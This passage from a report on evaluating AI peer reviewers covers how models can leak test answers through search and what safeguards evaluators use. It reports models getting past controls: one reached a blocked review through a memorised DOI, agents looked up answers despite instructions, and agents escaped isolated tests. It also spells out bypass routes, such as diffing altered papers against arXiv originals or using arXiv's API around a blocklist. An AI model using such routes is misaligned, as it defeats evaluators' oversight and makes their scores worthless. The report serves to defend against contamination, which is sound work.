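For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy to distinguish between models, so he made harder errors, some by deleting text. GPT-5.5 then found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

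The makers of a test can make planted errors easier or harder until the scores are useful for comparing models. Scores of 39% and 71% on two different sets therefore do not show how much models have improved or predict how many errors a model would find in real papers.

### Contradictions graded by severity

Sakana AI's benchmark is larger and gives each planted error a severity. Teo and colleagues collected 257 papers from five machine-learning conferences. At first they had a model contradict random sentences, but some of those sentences were central claims and others were minor technical details.

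They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each paper into a graph. The nodes are claims, evidence, methods, theorems and experimental details, and the links mostly show which nodes support which. A node's distance is the number of links on the shortest path from it to a main claim. A main claim has distance 0, a result that directly supports it has distance 1, and a setting used to obtain that result might have distance 2.

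The researchers picked one node at random at each distance in a paper, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the corresponding paragraph to contradict the original point. They put each contradiction into a separate copy of the paper, which produced 1,164 test items. For example, one paper reported that an image-recognition model's own pretrained component could protect it against manipulated images, and an altered copy stated that this component was insufficient.

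The table shows how often Sakana's system found the contradictions. In the last column, a contradiction counts as found if at least one of four reviews identified it.

| Distance from a main claim | One review | Four reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 32.4% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 21.5% |
| All distances | 28.3% | 41.0% |

These figures may be slightly too low because the model judge, o3, rejected some correct reviews. The judge saw the review and both versions of the paragraph. In a test on 50 reviews that correctly identified a contradiction, it accepted 86.8% of them on average.

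Detection falls with distance, which Teo and colleagues take as support for their measure of severity. Another possible explanation is that some of the distant contradictions are undetectable, and not merely less important. In one distance-3 example, GPT-4.1 changed several numerical settings in an experiment. A reader can't tell that anything is wrong unless another passage gives the original values or shows that the new ones can't be right.

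### Comparing the altered paper with the original

A planted error has no published correction, but the original paper is usually online. Teo and colleagues downloaded their papers from arXiv and concede that "a deliberately adversarial system" could find the original there and compare the two texts.

A model with search and a code tool could search for the title, download the arXiv version and run a program that lists the differences from the copy it was given. In Sakana's test, the main difference would be one paragraph. The model could report that paragraph and use the original wording to explain what was wrong. The comparison would be messier if the authors had since revised the arXiv version, but the model could also download earlier versions.

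This comparison reveals more than most withdrawal comments do, and it could work for nearly every paper in the test. Suppose GPT-5 made the comparison for 10% of the papers in FLAWS and had a hit rate of 95% on those. By the formula for inflated scores, its overall hit rate would rise from 39.1% to 44.7%. If it made the comparison for 90% of the papers, its overall hit rate would be 89.4%.

A model could also find the answer by accident. A paper's main claims usually appear in its abstract, which arXiv displays on the paper's page. If the altered abstract contradicts the one online, a model searching only for related work may find the discrepancy. The most severe planted errors, which alter main claims, are therefore probably the easiest to discover this way.

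In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system that reviewed 22,977 submissions to the AAAI-26 conference. They also tested it on published papers with planted errors. One stage of the system searches the web to assess a paper's significance and passes its findings to the stage that writes the review, so the system could in principle have found the original versions of the test papers.

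There is some evidence that models don't always look up the original paper when they can. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to arXiv, but according to its logs it never retrieved a paper, not even the cited ones, which it had good reason to check. An agent that searched more might well find the original. In the audit by Shao and colleagues, models often found the paper behind a research task and copied its solution.

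Having both texts would help a model much less if it didn't know which was the original. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested this with 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. In each pair, one plan described an experiment from a published paper and the other was a copy with a planted flaw. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Models saw both plans without labels and had to choose the sounder one.

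Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, while guessing would give 25%. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for some models, and they estimate that only 86% of the remaining pairs are valid. Even so, models often misjudged a change when given both versions. A model that downloads the original from arXiv can tell which version is the original without judging the change.

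A model could also make the comparison from memory if it had trained on the original. To prevent this, Zubeldia and colleagues used papers posted after the knowledge cutoff of every model in their study. Memory can mislead a model too. In the study by Ebadian and colleagues, one model claimed to recall the source paper, misquoted it and chose the flawed plan.

### Ways to block the comparison

The simplest protection is to turn search off, as Teo and colleagues did for their own system. If a test has to allow search, the evaluator could plant errors in unpublished papers, with their authors' permission. The originals would not be online for a model to download.

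Unpublished papers are scarcer than published ones, and many have not been peer reviewed, so they are more likely to contain errors besides the planted ones. The evaluator could not share the test without publishing the papers, and the protection would end once the authors posted their work. Authors' old drafts may contain real errors that a colleague caught before publication. A test made from those drafts would be realistic and have no public answer key, but someone would have to persuade authors to share them.

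Rewriting the whole text would slow the comparison down but not prevent it. The plans used by Ebadian and colleagues are about 1,050 words long, and models wrote them from facts extracted from the papers. A program that compared a plan with its source word by word would find differences everywhere, but a model could still check each detail against the paper.

Publishing the test puts its answer key online, which is the more familiar problem. Litvak posted the original papers, the altered papers and the errors on GitHub. He acknowledges that publishing the test "kills its utility", but argues that repeating the exercise with ten new papers should be easy. Evaluators can replace planted errors whenever they like, whereas newly withdrawn papers appear only when authors make mistakes and admit them. Replacing planted errors can still take many attempts, since the FLAWS researchers had to discard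 about 95% of the errors GPT-5 wrote.

### The cost in realism

An edit can leave traces that a real mistake would not. Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their contradictions. The raters judged that 34% did not cohere with the adjacent sentences and that 8% were obviously machine-written. A model might flag such a passage because it reads oddly, without understanding why the claim is wrong.

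The 34% figure probably overstates this problem, because a sentence that contradicts its paragraph will often clash with the sentences around it, even if a skilled human wrote it. The sample is also small, so the true share could be from about 20% to 50%.

A planted error may be easier to detect from the rest of the paper than from its wording. When an evaluator changes one claim in a sound paper, the other sections still support the original claim, so a model can find the error by noticing the disagreement. An author who makes a mistake usually believes it, so the rest of the paper tends to agree with it. The FLAWS researchers reduced this difference by letting models alter several passages, and the people who checked a sample found no surface inconsistencies. However, the experiments and results in each paper still came from work that did not contain the error.

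Nguyen and colleagues also worry that models may be good at noticing the kinds of errors that models write. Scores on planted errors would then overstate how well models find the errors that matter to experts. In a manual check, 33 of 40 planted errors were valid, but this doesn't show that they are typical. Litvak says he doesn't know how closely the errors he planted resemble those in real papers. His results on deletions suggest that models may do worse on real papers if those more often leave out something essential, such as a step in a proof.

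Sakana's system did worse on real errors, finding the exact problem in 16% of withdrawn papers. The fairest comparison is probably with its single-review score of 60.8% on planted contradictions of main claims, since the errors in the withdrawn papers were also serious enough to undermine the results. Teo and colleagues suggest that unnatural edits made the planted errors easier to find. This may partly explain the gap, but the two sets of papers differ in several other ways.

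One difference is that most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and physics rather than machine learning. When the judge accepted similar problems as well as exact matches, the system found 35.5% of the errors in computer science papers and 24.8% in mathematics papers. When only exact matches counted, the rates for the two fields were about equal. There were only 31 computer science papers, so these results don't settle how much the field matters.

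The type of error may matter more than its realism. The planted errors are contradictions, whereas many of the withdrawn papers contain a faulty step in a proof. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, where all the errors were planted, the best system's scores for false claims and altered formulas differed by 36 percentage points. Scores can therefore differ widely even when the errors are equally realistic.

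Paper length probably contributed too. Under the more lenient grading, Sakana's system found 32.2% of the errors in withdrawn papers of up to ten pages, but only 14.3% in those of 21 to 30 pages. The conference papers with planted errors have main texts of about ten pages.

Vague comments also made the withdrawn papers harder to grade than the planted errors. The conference papers had passed peer review, while a withdrawn preprint may have several serious flaws. A review that covers only a few of them could describe real flaws and still miss the one the author named.

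An evaluator could remove most of these differences by using mathematics papers that their authors later corrected, such as those collected by Barkallah and colleagues. The first version of each paper contains a real error. The evaluator could plant an error of the same type and importance in the corrected version, write equally detailed answer keys for both, and test a model on each version separately with search off. The two versions would have almost the same field, length and style, so consistently higher scores on the planted errors would be good evidence that being artificial makes them easier to find.

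## Tasks in which a reviewer should search

### What a test without search leaves out

A referee who doubts a step in a proof can look up the theorem it relies on or read the paper the author cites. An AI reviewer with web search can do the same, and this is the strongest objection to tool-free tests. If a journal will use a system with search, the system's score without search may understate how useful it will be.

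Search also prevents some mistakes. Teo and colleagues gave their literature agent web access partly because a model knows little about work published after its knowledge cutoff. Without search, a reviewer might complain that a recent method doesn't exist, or praise an already published idea as new. When Jayaram and colleagues offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool to conference authors, the authors reported errors about dates and outdated knowledge. The researchers addressed these partly by improving the tool's search.

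Litvak argues that even a system that caught every error would fall short of an expert. It would also need an up-to-date public record of what is known about each scientific hypothesis to judge a new finding against the rest of the evidence. Models learn some of this in training, but he thinks they can't yet weigh conflicting evidence as an expert would.

On some reviewing tasks, a model may lose little by working without search. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) does no literature search. When judging whether to accept conference papers, it was right 69% of the time for papers from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 66% for human reviewers. For later papers, both were right 66% of the time. However, human reviewers often disagree about acceptance, so matching their accuracy is a low standard, and the comparison doesn't show how much better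 the automated reviewer would have done with search.

### Why reading and retrieval need separate scores

Turning search on would not make a test on withdrawn papers realistic. A journal needs a reviewer for new submissions, whose errors nobody has reported yet. A model that does well on withdrawn papers by finding the authors' comments would find none for a new submission. Its score with search could therefore overstate its usefulness by more than its score without search understates it.

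Finding an error in a document and finding other documents that bear on it are different abilities, and a system can be good at one and bad at the other. A single score doesn't reveal which one needs work. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a test from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, separates them by asking the same science questions under four conditions:

- the question alone
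- the question and the concepts needed to answer it
- the question and documents that contain those concepts
- the question, those documents and others on the same topic that don't help

The models had no web access, and reviewers checked that no document revealed the answer. A model that does well when given the concepts but badly when given the documents has trouble extracting what it needs from them. If its score falls again when the unhelpful documents are added, it is easily distracted. Some models did worse with the full set of documents than with the question alone.

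An evaluator could test error-finding in much the same way, giving the model first the paper alone and then the paper with the relevant passages from the works it cites. The difference in results would show how much those passages help a model that doesn't have to find them. A third run, in which the model has to find the passages itself, would test retrieval.

*From Intent to Evidence* (2026) instead divides the credit for each research task between search and reasoning. Perplexity's research agent had the highest search score (12.9%) and Grok's had the highest reasoning score (21.6%), so the best system depends on which ability matters more. But the credit is divided according to what each task is thought to require, so it is weaker evidence of how a system reached its answer than a comparison between conditions.

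### Checking references and cited theorems

A reader can't tell from a paper alone whether every work it cites exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. The audit doesn't prove that language models invented all of these references, since fraud is another possible cause.

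*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that the number of papers with invented references at a group of computational linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Most of these papers had only a few invented references mixed in with real ones, so a reviewer from another specialty would be unlikely to notice them. Comparing the cited titles with a database was enough to detect them.

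Automatic checks still raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had other problems, such as wrong authors. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the bad ones. Common causes of error were faulty extraction of references from PDFs and gaps in the databases, so someone has to check the flagged references by hand.

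Checking that a cited theorem says what the author claims is harder. The theorem may be real but apply only under conditions that the new proof doesn't meet. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that such problems were common when no separate agent checked the citations. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 invented theorems, credited results to the wrong source and cited papers that didn't contain the claimed statement. A proof with such a citation can look sound to anyone who reads only the proof.

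The program in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) looks up each reference on arXiv and accepts it if an author's surname matches or more than half of the title does. Otherwise, it marks the reference for a web check. A simple database query like this is not enough here, because a match suggests that the paper exists but doesn't show what its theorems state.

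Barkallah and colleagues prompted a proof checker with web search to find a credible source for every cited result, quote the result's full hypotheses and conclusion, and compare them with how the proof used the result. The model had to report an error if it could not confirm every hypothesis. This rule should catch many misused theorems, but it probably also penalises correct citations of old books and articles that are not freely available online.

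Zhang and Abernethy excluded papers whose error lay in a key reference, so their test doesn't measure how well a model checks an author's sources, which is a large part of a referee's job in mathematics.

### Checking that a result is new

A paper can be correct and still not be worth publishing, because someone else proved the result first. The 26 mathematics papers in *Beyond Correctness* were withdrawn for this reason. A model can't establish this fault from the document alone, because it depends on an earlier paper. Without search, the model could only recognise the result from its training.

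The project built a system to detect such cases. It translates a theorem into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and tests whether standard automatic methods can prove it. It then searches Lean's main library. If it finds no match there, it searches two indexes that together hold about 17 million statements from papers and books. A language model compares the theorem with the closest matches.

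In a detailed trial on five of the withdrawn papers, the system produced faithful translations of four theorems but didn't find the earlier result for any of them. The problem was that the indexes didn't contain the earlier works. A search by name for the 12 works identified in the withdrawal comments found none of them in either index. Most dated from before 1991, when arXiv opened. Hardy and Littlewood, for example, proved one of the results in about 1928.

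The trial also exposed two simpler mistakes. The system judged that a 2012 paper repeated one from 2018, and it matched three of the seven papers it could process to their own entries in the index. The fix was to exclude later works and the paper under review. The AI reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) similarly ignores anything published less than three months before the paper was submitted. Without this rule, it criticised authors for not citing work that didn't exist when they wrote.

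This task requires search. A general web search might find old results that the indexes lack, but it could also find the withdrawal comment. If the comment names the earlier work, a model could answer correctly without comparing any theorems.

Finding the earlier work seems harder for models than recognising it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that models given a paper and a possible predecessor judged the overlap fairly well. But when they had to search a collection of three million papers, they found fewer than a tenth of the hard targets. Those models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

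Web search has not made deployed AI reviewers reliable judges of a paper's significance. In the system that Biswas and colleagues built for the AAAI-26 conference, the stage with web search found 53% of planted errors about a paper's significance. A single prompt found 26%, but the search stage also had more specific instructions, so search may not explain the whole difference. The most frequent complaint from authors and reviewers who commented on the system was that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

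### When a user asks about a retracted paper

Someone who asks a chatbot about a paper usually wants to know whether they can rely on it. If the journal has retracted the paper, the chatbot should find the notice and mention it, although looking up the notice would invalidate a test of error-finding.

Labenbacher and colleagues tested this behaviour by asking nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted in the Retraction Watch database. They first asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article. They then asked whether the article had been retracted, and why.

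The researchers asked each tool each question twice, and two of them rated the answers. Vague warnings, such as calling an article "controversial", counted as wrong. The table shows the results.

| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles included in topic overviews without a warning | Questions with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 6.7% |
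| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 16.0% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 16.0% |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 22.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 10.7% |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9.3% |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 10.7% |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 25.3% |

The last three tools did worst, although they are designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on their own databases, which may not be updated when a journal retracts an article. The test used only 15 articles, 13 of them medical, and small differences between tools mean little with so few articles. The overview results may also overstate how well some tools did, because a tool passed if it never found the article.

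Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. The list had 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. The other 32 were by other researchers named J. Boldt.

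On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. This suggests that they were partly guessing from his reputation instead of checking each paper. When the researchers questioned seven chatbots again three months later, some answers had become vaguer, for example calling a paper "worth double-checking".

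A chatbot with search may also fail to check a paper that the user uploads. Tay gave OpenAI's o3 a retracted paper and asked for a summary. The summary left out the retraction, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across the page, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Tay recommends that tools extract the paper's identifier from an uploaded file, look up its status and warn the user.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well research systems handle retractions:

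*R* = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all works cited as support).

A system that cites 50 works in support of its claims, including two retracted works it doesn't warn about, would score 0.96. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checked for them might still score about 0.998 on ordinary topics. The score is therefore most useful on topics where many papers have been retracted.

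All these tests measure whether a tool finds and reports a paper's status. A tool could do this perfectly by checking a database and still be unable to find an error in a proof, so the results can't replace a tool-free test.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's tool combines reading and search, and its best-known result is a single score for both. The tool found 26 of the 29 SPOT errors (89.7%), while one call to the same model found 16 (55.2%). Jayaram and colleagues call this a 34% improvement, meaning 34 percentage points, which is about 63% more errors found.

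The tool's design gives good reason to expect an improvement even without search. A single call may not have enough room to work through every proof in a long paper, so the tool assigns more computation to the difficult segments and gives the agent checking each segment the full paper for context. The tool uses Google Search at the final stage, where another agent combines the reports and removes duplicates.

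The researchers do not mention blocking retraction notices, withdrawal comments or corrected versions, so the final agent could have come across one in its searches.

Lookup is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The single call missed 13 errors, and the tool must have found at least ten of them to reach 26. For lookup to account for that, the final agent would have had to find corrections for nearly all of these, although its searches were meant to check references and theorems, not the paper itself. Quite possibly, the earlier agents had already found all 26 errors and search contributed nothing.

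Google's trials with conference authors provide some evidence that the tool can find errors without looking up published corrections. Authors used an earlier version on more than 4,700 papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, so any errors would not yet have had public corrections. In a survey, 11.6% of the 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of the 733 ICML respondents said the tool had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix.

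The survey shows that the tool finds real errors, but not that it finds 90% of them. It can't replace the missing control, because most authors didn't respond and nobody counted the errors the tool missed.

The distinction matters for one of the researchers' main conclusions, that nearly all the SPOT papers' authors would have caught their errors if they had used the tool before publishing. No corrections would have existed then, so the conclusion holds only if the tool didn't need them to find the errors. The researchers could check this by grading the segment agents' reports from before the final stage, provided that those agents had no search either, or by running the whole tool again with search off.

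## Allowing search while keeping the correction out of reach

To test a model reviewer that checks references and cited theorems, an evaluator has to let it search. The model should be able to find what a referee could have found when the paper was submitted, but nothing that later revealed the error. CAISI uses a similar standard in its tests, counting a solution as contaminated if the agent used information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real setting the test imitates. No single safeguard enforces this standard completely, so evaluators usually combine several.

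### Blocklists

A blocklist stops the search tool from returning or opening certain sites or pages. Barkallah and colleagues used one in their second test, FirstProofGradingBench (2026). The test is based on First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research. Four systems attempted the project's second set of problems, and mathematicians refereed the proofs. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 of the 39 proofs, 13 of them flawed, and compiled a list of 24 errors from the referees' reports.

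In this test, a model must quote each faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it. The prompt includes an instruction to check that the objects in the proof are well defined, and the model may search the web for definitions the proof cites. Because the referees' reports are public, the researchers banned GitHub and the First Proof website and audited the list of sites the agents visited. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proof directly and 66% when it checked the proof in separate steps. It had web search both times, so the comparison doesn't measure how much search helped.

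A short blocklist made sense for this test because the proofs were new and the reports were probably on only a few sites. The test is now on Hugging Face too, so anyone who reuses it needs a longer blocklist.

The correction is harder to hide when a paper has been withdrawn, because the withdrawal comment is on arXiv along with much of the literature a model might need to check the proof. Blocking the whole site would remove most of the benefit of search. If only the paper's own page were blocked, the model could still find other copies of the comment, such as the one in the collection by Rao and colleagues, and any corrected version the author posted under a new title.

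Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam has 27 patterns, and the software blocks any web address that contains one of them. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and several study websites. Others cover single pages, such as a post on X, a discussion on Hacker News or an article on Medium. Anthropic probably added these pages one at a time as it discovered leaks. If so, the list could not have protected the runs in which those leaks first appeared.

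The list also blocks the addresses of the abstract page, PDF and web version of two arXiv papers. It would not stop a model from requesting either paper's record through arXiv's API, because that address has a different form. Anthropic applied the list to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. An evaluator using withdrawn papers would need to do the same, because a search result's extract may include the withdrawal comment even if the model can't open the page.

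A filter can also check the text of a page, which helps when a copy of the answer is at an unexpected address. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built such a filter for a test based on Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical questions. An agent has to answer a review's question from other sources. The filter removes search results from Cochrane's websites, results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or the review's title, and results published after the review. When the agent opens a page, the filter also searches the text for "Cochrane" and the review's title.

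The researchers checked 150 outputs from the agents' tools by hand, half of which the filter had blocked. About 93% of the blocked outputs contained a leak. The filter caught every copy of the reviews but missed some indirect leaks, such as news coverage of a review. The reported figures imply that about two of the 75 outputs it let through contained a leak, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. But an agent may read dozens of outputs while answering one question, so even a low rate per output could expose many answers.

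One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also got around the filter. It had memorized a review's DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give a paper, and used the browsing tool to request the article from the database Europe PMC. Jung and colleagues blocked this route after noticing it, and describe their filter as a set of rules that has to keep changing. A model might do the same with a withdrawn paper, since it could have learned the arXiv number in training without learning why the author withdrew the paper.

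### Date limits

A correction appears after the paper it corrects, so limiting search to pages from before the paper's publication should exclude the correction wherever it is posted, without anyone having to list sites to block. For a planted error, the cutoff has to be before the original paper first appeared, because the original reveals the answer.

A date limit can only work if the search tool has the correct date for each page. Perplexity's filter relies on the metadata of indexed pages, and Han and colleagues note that it may fail to filter pages that lack metadata. Even the lower scores they measured under a date limit may therefore have benefited from later pages.

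A page dated before the cutoff can also contain newer information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions, collecting roughly 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained information from after the cutoff that strongly suggested or revealed the outcome. At least one page stated the answer directly for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

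Many of these pages had changed since their listed date. For example, a database of missile launches first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile test in December 2023. Checking the dates again doesn't always help, because some pages show the wrong date. One page dated 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

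The same thing can happen when an author withdraws a paper. arXiv records the withdrawal as a new version at the paper's existing address, and the page shows both the original submission date and the date of the latest version. For Oliynyk's paper, these are August 2002 and March 2004. If a search with a cutoff at the end of 2003 filtered by submission date, it would return this page, including the comment that names Lemma 7.4. Filtering by the later date would block the page.

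Journals usually publish a retraction notice as a separate document with its own date, so a working date filter should exclude it. But they also add "RETRACTED" to the original article's page and often link to the notice there. That page generally keeps its original publication date, so a model could still find it and learn that the paper was retracted.

Evaluators can make date limits more reliable by limiting search to scholarly databases. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) does this for 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published between July and September 2026. The agent gets a study's research question and must find suitable public data and try to reproduce the result. It can search the literature, but general web search is off, and its code can reach only approved sites. The tools also block the target study's identifiers and its pages on the publisher's site.

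The tools apply the date limit in each query and then check the date of every record returned. The second check was necessary because databases sometimes list 1 January when the exact date is unknown. A paper from November would then appear ten months older and could pass a limit set in June. None of the 8,071 records returned was dated after the limit, so the software applied it consistently, though some of the dates could still be wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a source that passes the filter may still contain the answer.

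Literature tools often list the papers that cite a given paper. These lists need a date limit too, because if the paper has a known error, one of the later papers citing it could well be a rebuttal. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a test that limits search results by date but not lists of citing papers. Li and colleagues removed such lists from their tools.

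### Frozen collections

A frozen collection replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents stored by the evaluator. The model searches only this set, so it can't open a correction notice that isn't in it. Because the collection doesn't change as live search results do, two models tested months apart can search the same material.

To build a collection, an evaluator chooses which papers to include, downloads them, removes duplicates and creates a search index. The collection in *RINI* (2026), for example, has 50,932 arXiv papers from three fields of computer science, posted between 2018 and 2023. The researchers removed six others with duplicate titles. The search tool combines a keyword search with one that compares meanings. For each test case, the researchers record which version of the paper they used as evidence and the date of that version, so that others can check whether it was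 available in time.

*ScholarCatalyst* (October 2026) is a benchmark in which research agents look for earlier papers that could have inspired a new project. The agents search a frozen local collection of titles and abstracts and have no access to the web or to the paper that the project produced. For each task, the software hides everything published after that paper, which leaves a median of about 190,000 papers to search.

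A frozen collection for an error-finding test has to leave out the retraction notice and any corrected version of the paper. If the evaluator planted the error, the original paper must also be left out. Later papers that discuss the error could reveal it too, but a date limit should remove most of them.

The withdrawal comment can still be included by accident. If an evaluator downloads arXiv's current records today, the record for Oliynyk's paper will have an abstract that names the faulty lemma. The evaluator has to store the record of an earlier version, with that version's abstract, because selecting papers by their original submission date would still leave the current abstract in place.

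In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew the 51 proof tasks of ResearchProofBench from published mathematics papers. For each arXiv paper, the benchmark's search tool returns the latest version released before the task's cutoff, with the abstract from that time. If no such version is available, the tool does not return the live page instead. These rules would exclude a withdrawal comment added after the cutoff.

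The main weakness of a frozen collection is that it may omit text the model needs. The agents in ScholarCatalyst and in the work of Miao and colleagues can search only titles and abstracts, which seldom state a theorem's exact conditions. A model needs those conditions to check whether a proof uses a cited theorem correctly. An evaluator testing this skill should include the full text of every work the paper cites, where copyright allows, and enough other papers that the model still has to search. Old books and articles will often be missing, as they were from the indexes in *Beyond Correctness*.

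### Why filtered search is not a neutral baseline

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, found that filtered search was worse than no search, even though a model could in principle ignore results that don't help. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the collection mixes documents that people have confirmed support the answers with "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support them.

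The researchers removed every document that supported an answer and left the search tool running. They gave six models four attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On average, the models solved 6.2% of the questions with this filtered search and 26.1% with no tools. All six did worse with search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

In a related analysis with the collection intact, more than half of the models' queries started from their own guesses rather than from something they had found. The researchers conclude that they mainly used search to confirm what they already suspected. When the models found no confirmation, they often gave up a correct answer or followed a misleading document.

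This experiment is harsher than a filtered error-finding test would be, because it removed all the useful evidence and left only irrelevant or misleading documents. An evaluator who removes one withdrawal comment leaves the cited theorems and background literature in place, and the model still has the paper itself. Restricted tools can also help a great deal when they provide something the task requires. In the test by Li and colleagues, models passed 47 percentage points more tasks on average with data and filtered search than with neither.

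A smaller version of the problem could still affect an error-finding test. A model that suspects a lemma is wrong might search for other people's objections, find none because the evaluator has hidden them, and drop its own objection. This is more likely if the prompt tells the model to confirm its criticisms online, as one of Sakana's prompts does. So a lower score with filtered search than without tools would not show that the model had become worse at reading proofs.

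It also means that the difference between scores with open and filtered search does not measure leakage alone. In the test by Jung and colleagues, the filter lowered agents' scores by 0.020 to 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best agent scored 0.337 with the filter on. Much of the drop probably came from hiding the reviews, which contained the answers. But the filter also blocked some harmless pages, and the agents may have searched less effectively when they found less.

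### Canary strings and gated datasets

A canary string is a unique piece of text that test makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and exclude any document that contains it. An evaluator's search tool could use the same string to block copies of the test.

Canary strings work only if every copy includes them. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face with the string removed. A blog post that summarizes a few test items is also unlikely to include it.

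People have to request access to a gated dataset before they can download it. Both of those tests were gated, but users with access had uploaded open copies. Han and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may get past simple gates or encryption by themselves.

For tests made from withdrawn papers, canary strings and gating protect the evaluator's dataset but not the withdrawal comments it came from. Those comments are on public arXiv pages that have no canary string. Both methods are more useful for planted errors, since the evaluator's files may be the only place where those errors are described. Even then, a model could find the original paper and compare it with the altered copy.

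### Rules and isolation

Evaluators can also tell the model not to look up the answer, which is easy but isn't enough. Li and colleagues quote a finding by Jung and colleagues that agents retrieved the published conclusions "even when instructed not to".

Clear rules are still useful, because a model can't be expected to follow a rule it was never given. CAISI reviewed its own prompts and found that one computer-security test never told models not to look up published solutions. Another test banned all additional information about a software flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for models to download the program's source code. The revised prompt allows the source code but bans published analyses of the flaw. CAISI recommends that evaluators state only the rules they intend to enforce, then check the records for violations.

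An error-finding test could similarly allow the model to look up definitions, cited theorems and earlier work, but forbid it to search for the paper itself, other versions of it or comments on it. This rule would also make the audit easier, since a query containing the paper's title would be a clear violation even if it returned nothing.

CAISI recommends choosing the level of internet access to suit the task. It now runs its coding tests fully offline. In its computer-security tests, models can install software and visit sites on an approved list. It plans to keep monitoring what models try to access, in case these limits also prevent legitimate work. An approved list is usually safer than a blocklist because it blocks sites nobody thought of, but it doesn't help if an approved site has the answer, as arXiv often does.

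Isolation can also fail. In 2026, AI agents got out of several supposedly isolated tests, and in October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### Log audits and reruns

A log audit looks for leaks that got past the other safeguards. The evaluator needs a record of every query, every search result and every page the model opened. Many commercial research agents don't provide one, so Wang and colleagues call for agents' search records to be open to inspection.

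Their three checks could be adapted to withdrawn papers. A program would compare the addresses in the log with a list of places where the paper or its withdrawal comment is known to appear. It would also look for long stretches of text shared with the withdrawal comment. Finally, a model would read the remaining pages and judge whether any revealed the error in other words. The last check matters most for rebuttals and corrected versions, which may not repeat the comment's wording.

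When models do such reviews, CAISI suggests starting with one that flags too much, since people can dismiss false alarms but can't check a leak the model didn't flag. Its reviewing models became more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. CAISI also combines the judgements of several models.

BioStudyBench also checks what the agent remembers. After each run, a program looks up every paper the agent came across or cited, including those cited from memory, and flags any that appeared after the cutoff. In an error-finding test, this check could reveal that a model knew of a later correction without searching for it.

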